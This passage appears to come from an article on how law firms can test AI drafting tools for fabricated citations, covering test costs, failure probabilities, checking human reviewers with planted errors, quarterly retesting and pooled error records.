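| Total | 374 hours |

Yang and colleagues valued lawyers' time at between $125 and $1,000 an hour, depending on where the lawyers came from. At those rates, the test would cost roughly $47,000 to $374,000. Lawyers would spend almost half their time on the test looking for omissions. A large firm could afford that, but for small firms and legal aid organisations it would make more sense for a bar association or court system to run the test and publish the results.

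A strict test will also reject some fairly good tools. A tool that produced a fabricated citation in one draft out of 200 would have a 53% chance of failing the first part (1 − 0.995¹⁵⁰). The firm could reduce that risk by testing more drafts and allowing a few errors.

The firm would still need to check drafts from a tool that passes. At the upper limit of 2%, ten of the firm's 500 briefs each year would contain an invented citation or quotation before review. The firm should also test its reviewers by planting 60 fabrications in practice drafts and giving the drafts to the lawyers who normally check briefs. The lawyers should not know which drafts contain planted errors, and the firm should keep those drafts separate from live cases. If the lawyers caught 57 of the fabrications, or 95%, and did as well in real work, the expected number of faulty filings would fall from ten a year to one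 every two years.

The result also needs an expiry date, because vendors update models and courts overrule cases. If the firm finished testing on 15 January 2027, it could set a retest for 15 April, or earlier if the vendor changed the model or search system. Williams cites a recommendation to rerun benchmarks every quarter. If the share of drafts with fabricated citations had risen to 10%, a quarterly check of 30 new drafts would have about a 96% chance of including at least one such draft, but it could easily miss a smaller increase. The firm would still need to repeat the full test from time to time, with different cases.

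Between tests, the firm should record every error that reviewers find in AI drafts of real briefs, along with any that opponents or judges find later. If tools that did better on the test also had fewer recorded errors, the firm would have evidence that its test predicts performance at work. One firm is unlikely to use enough different tools to establish this, so several would have to pool their records.
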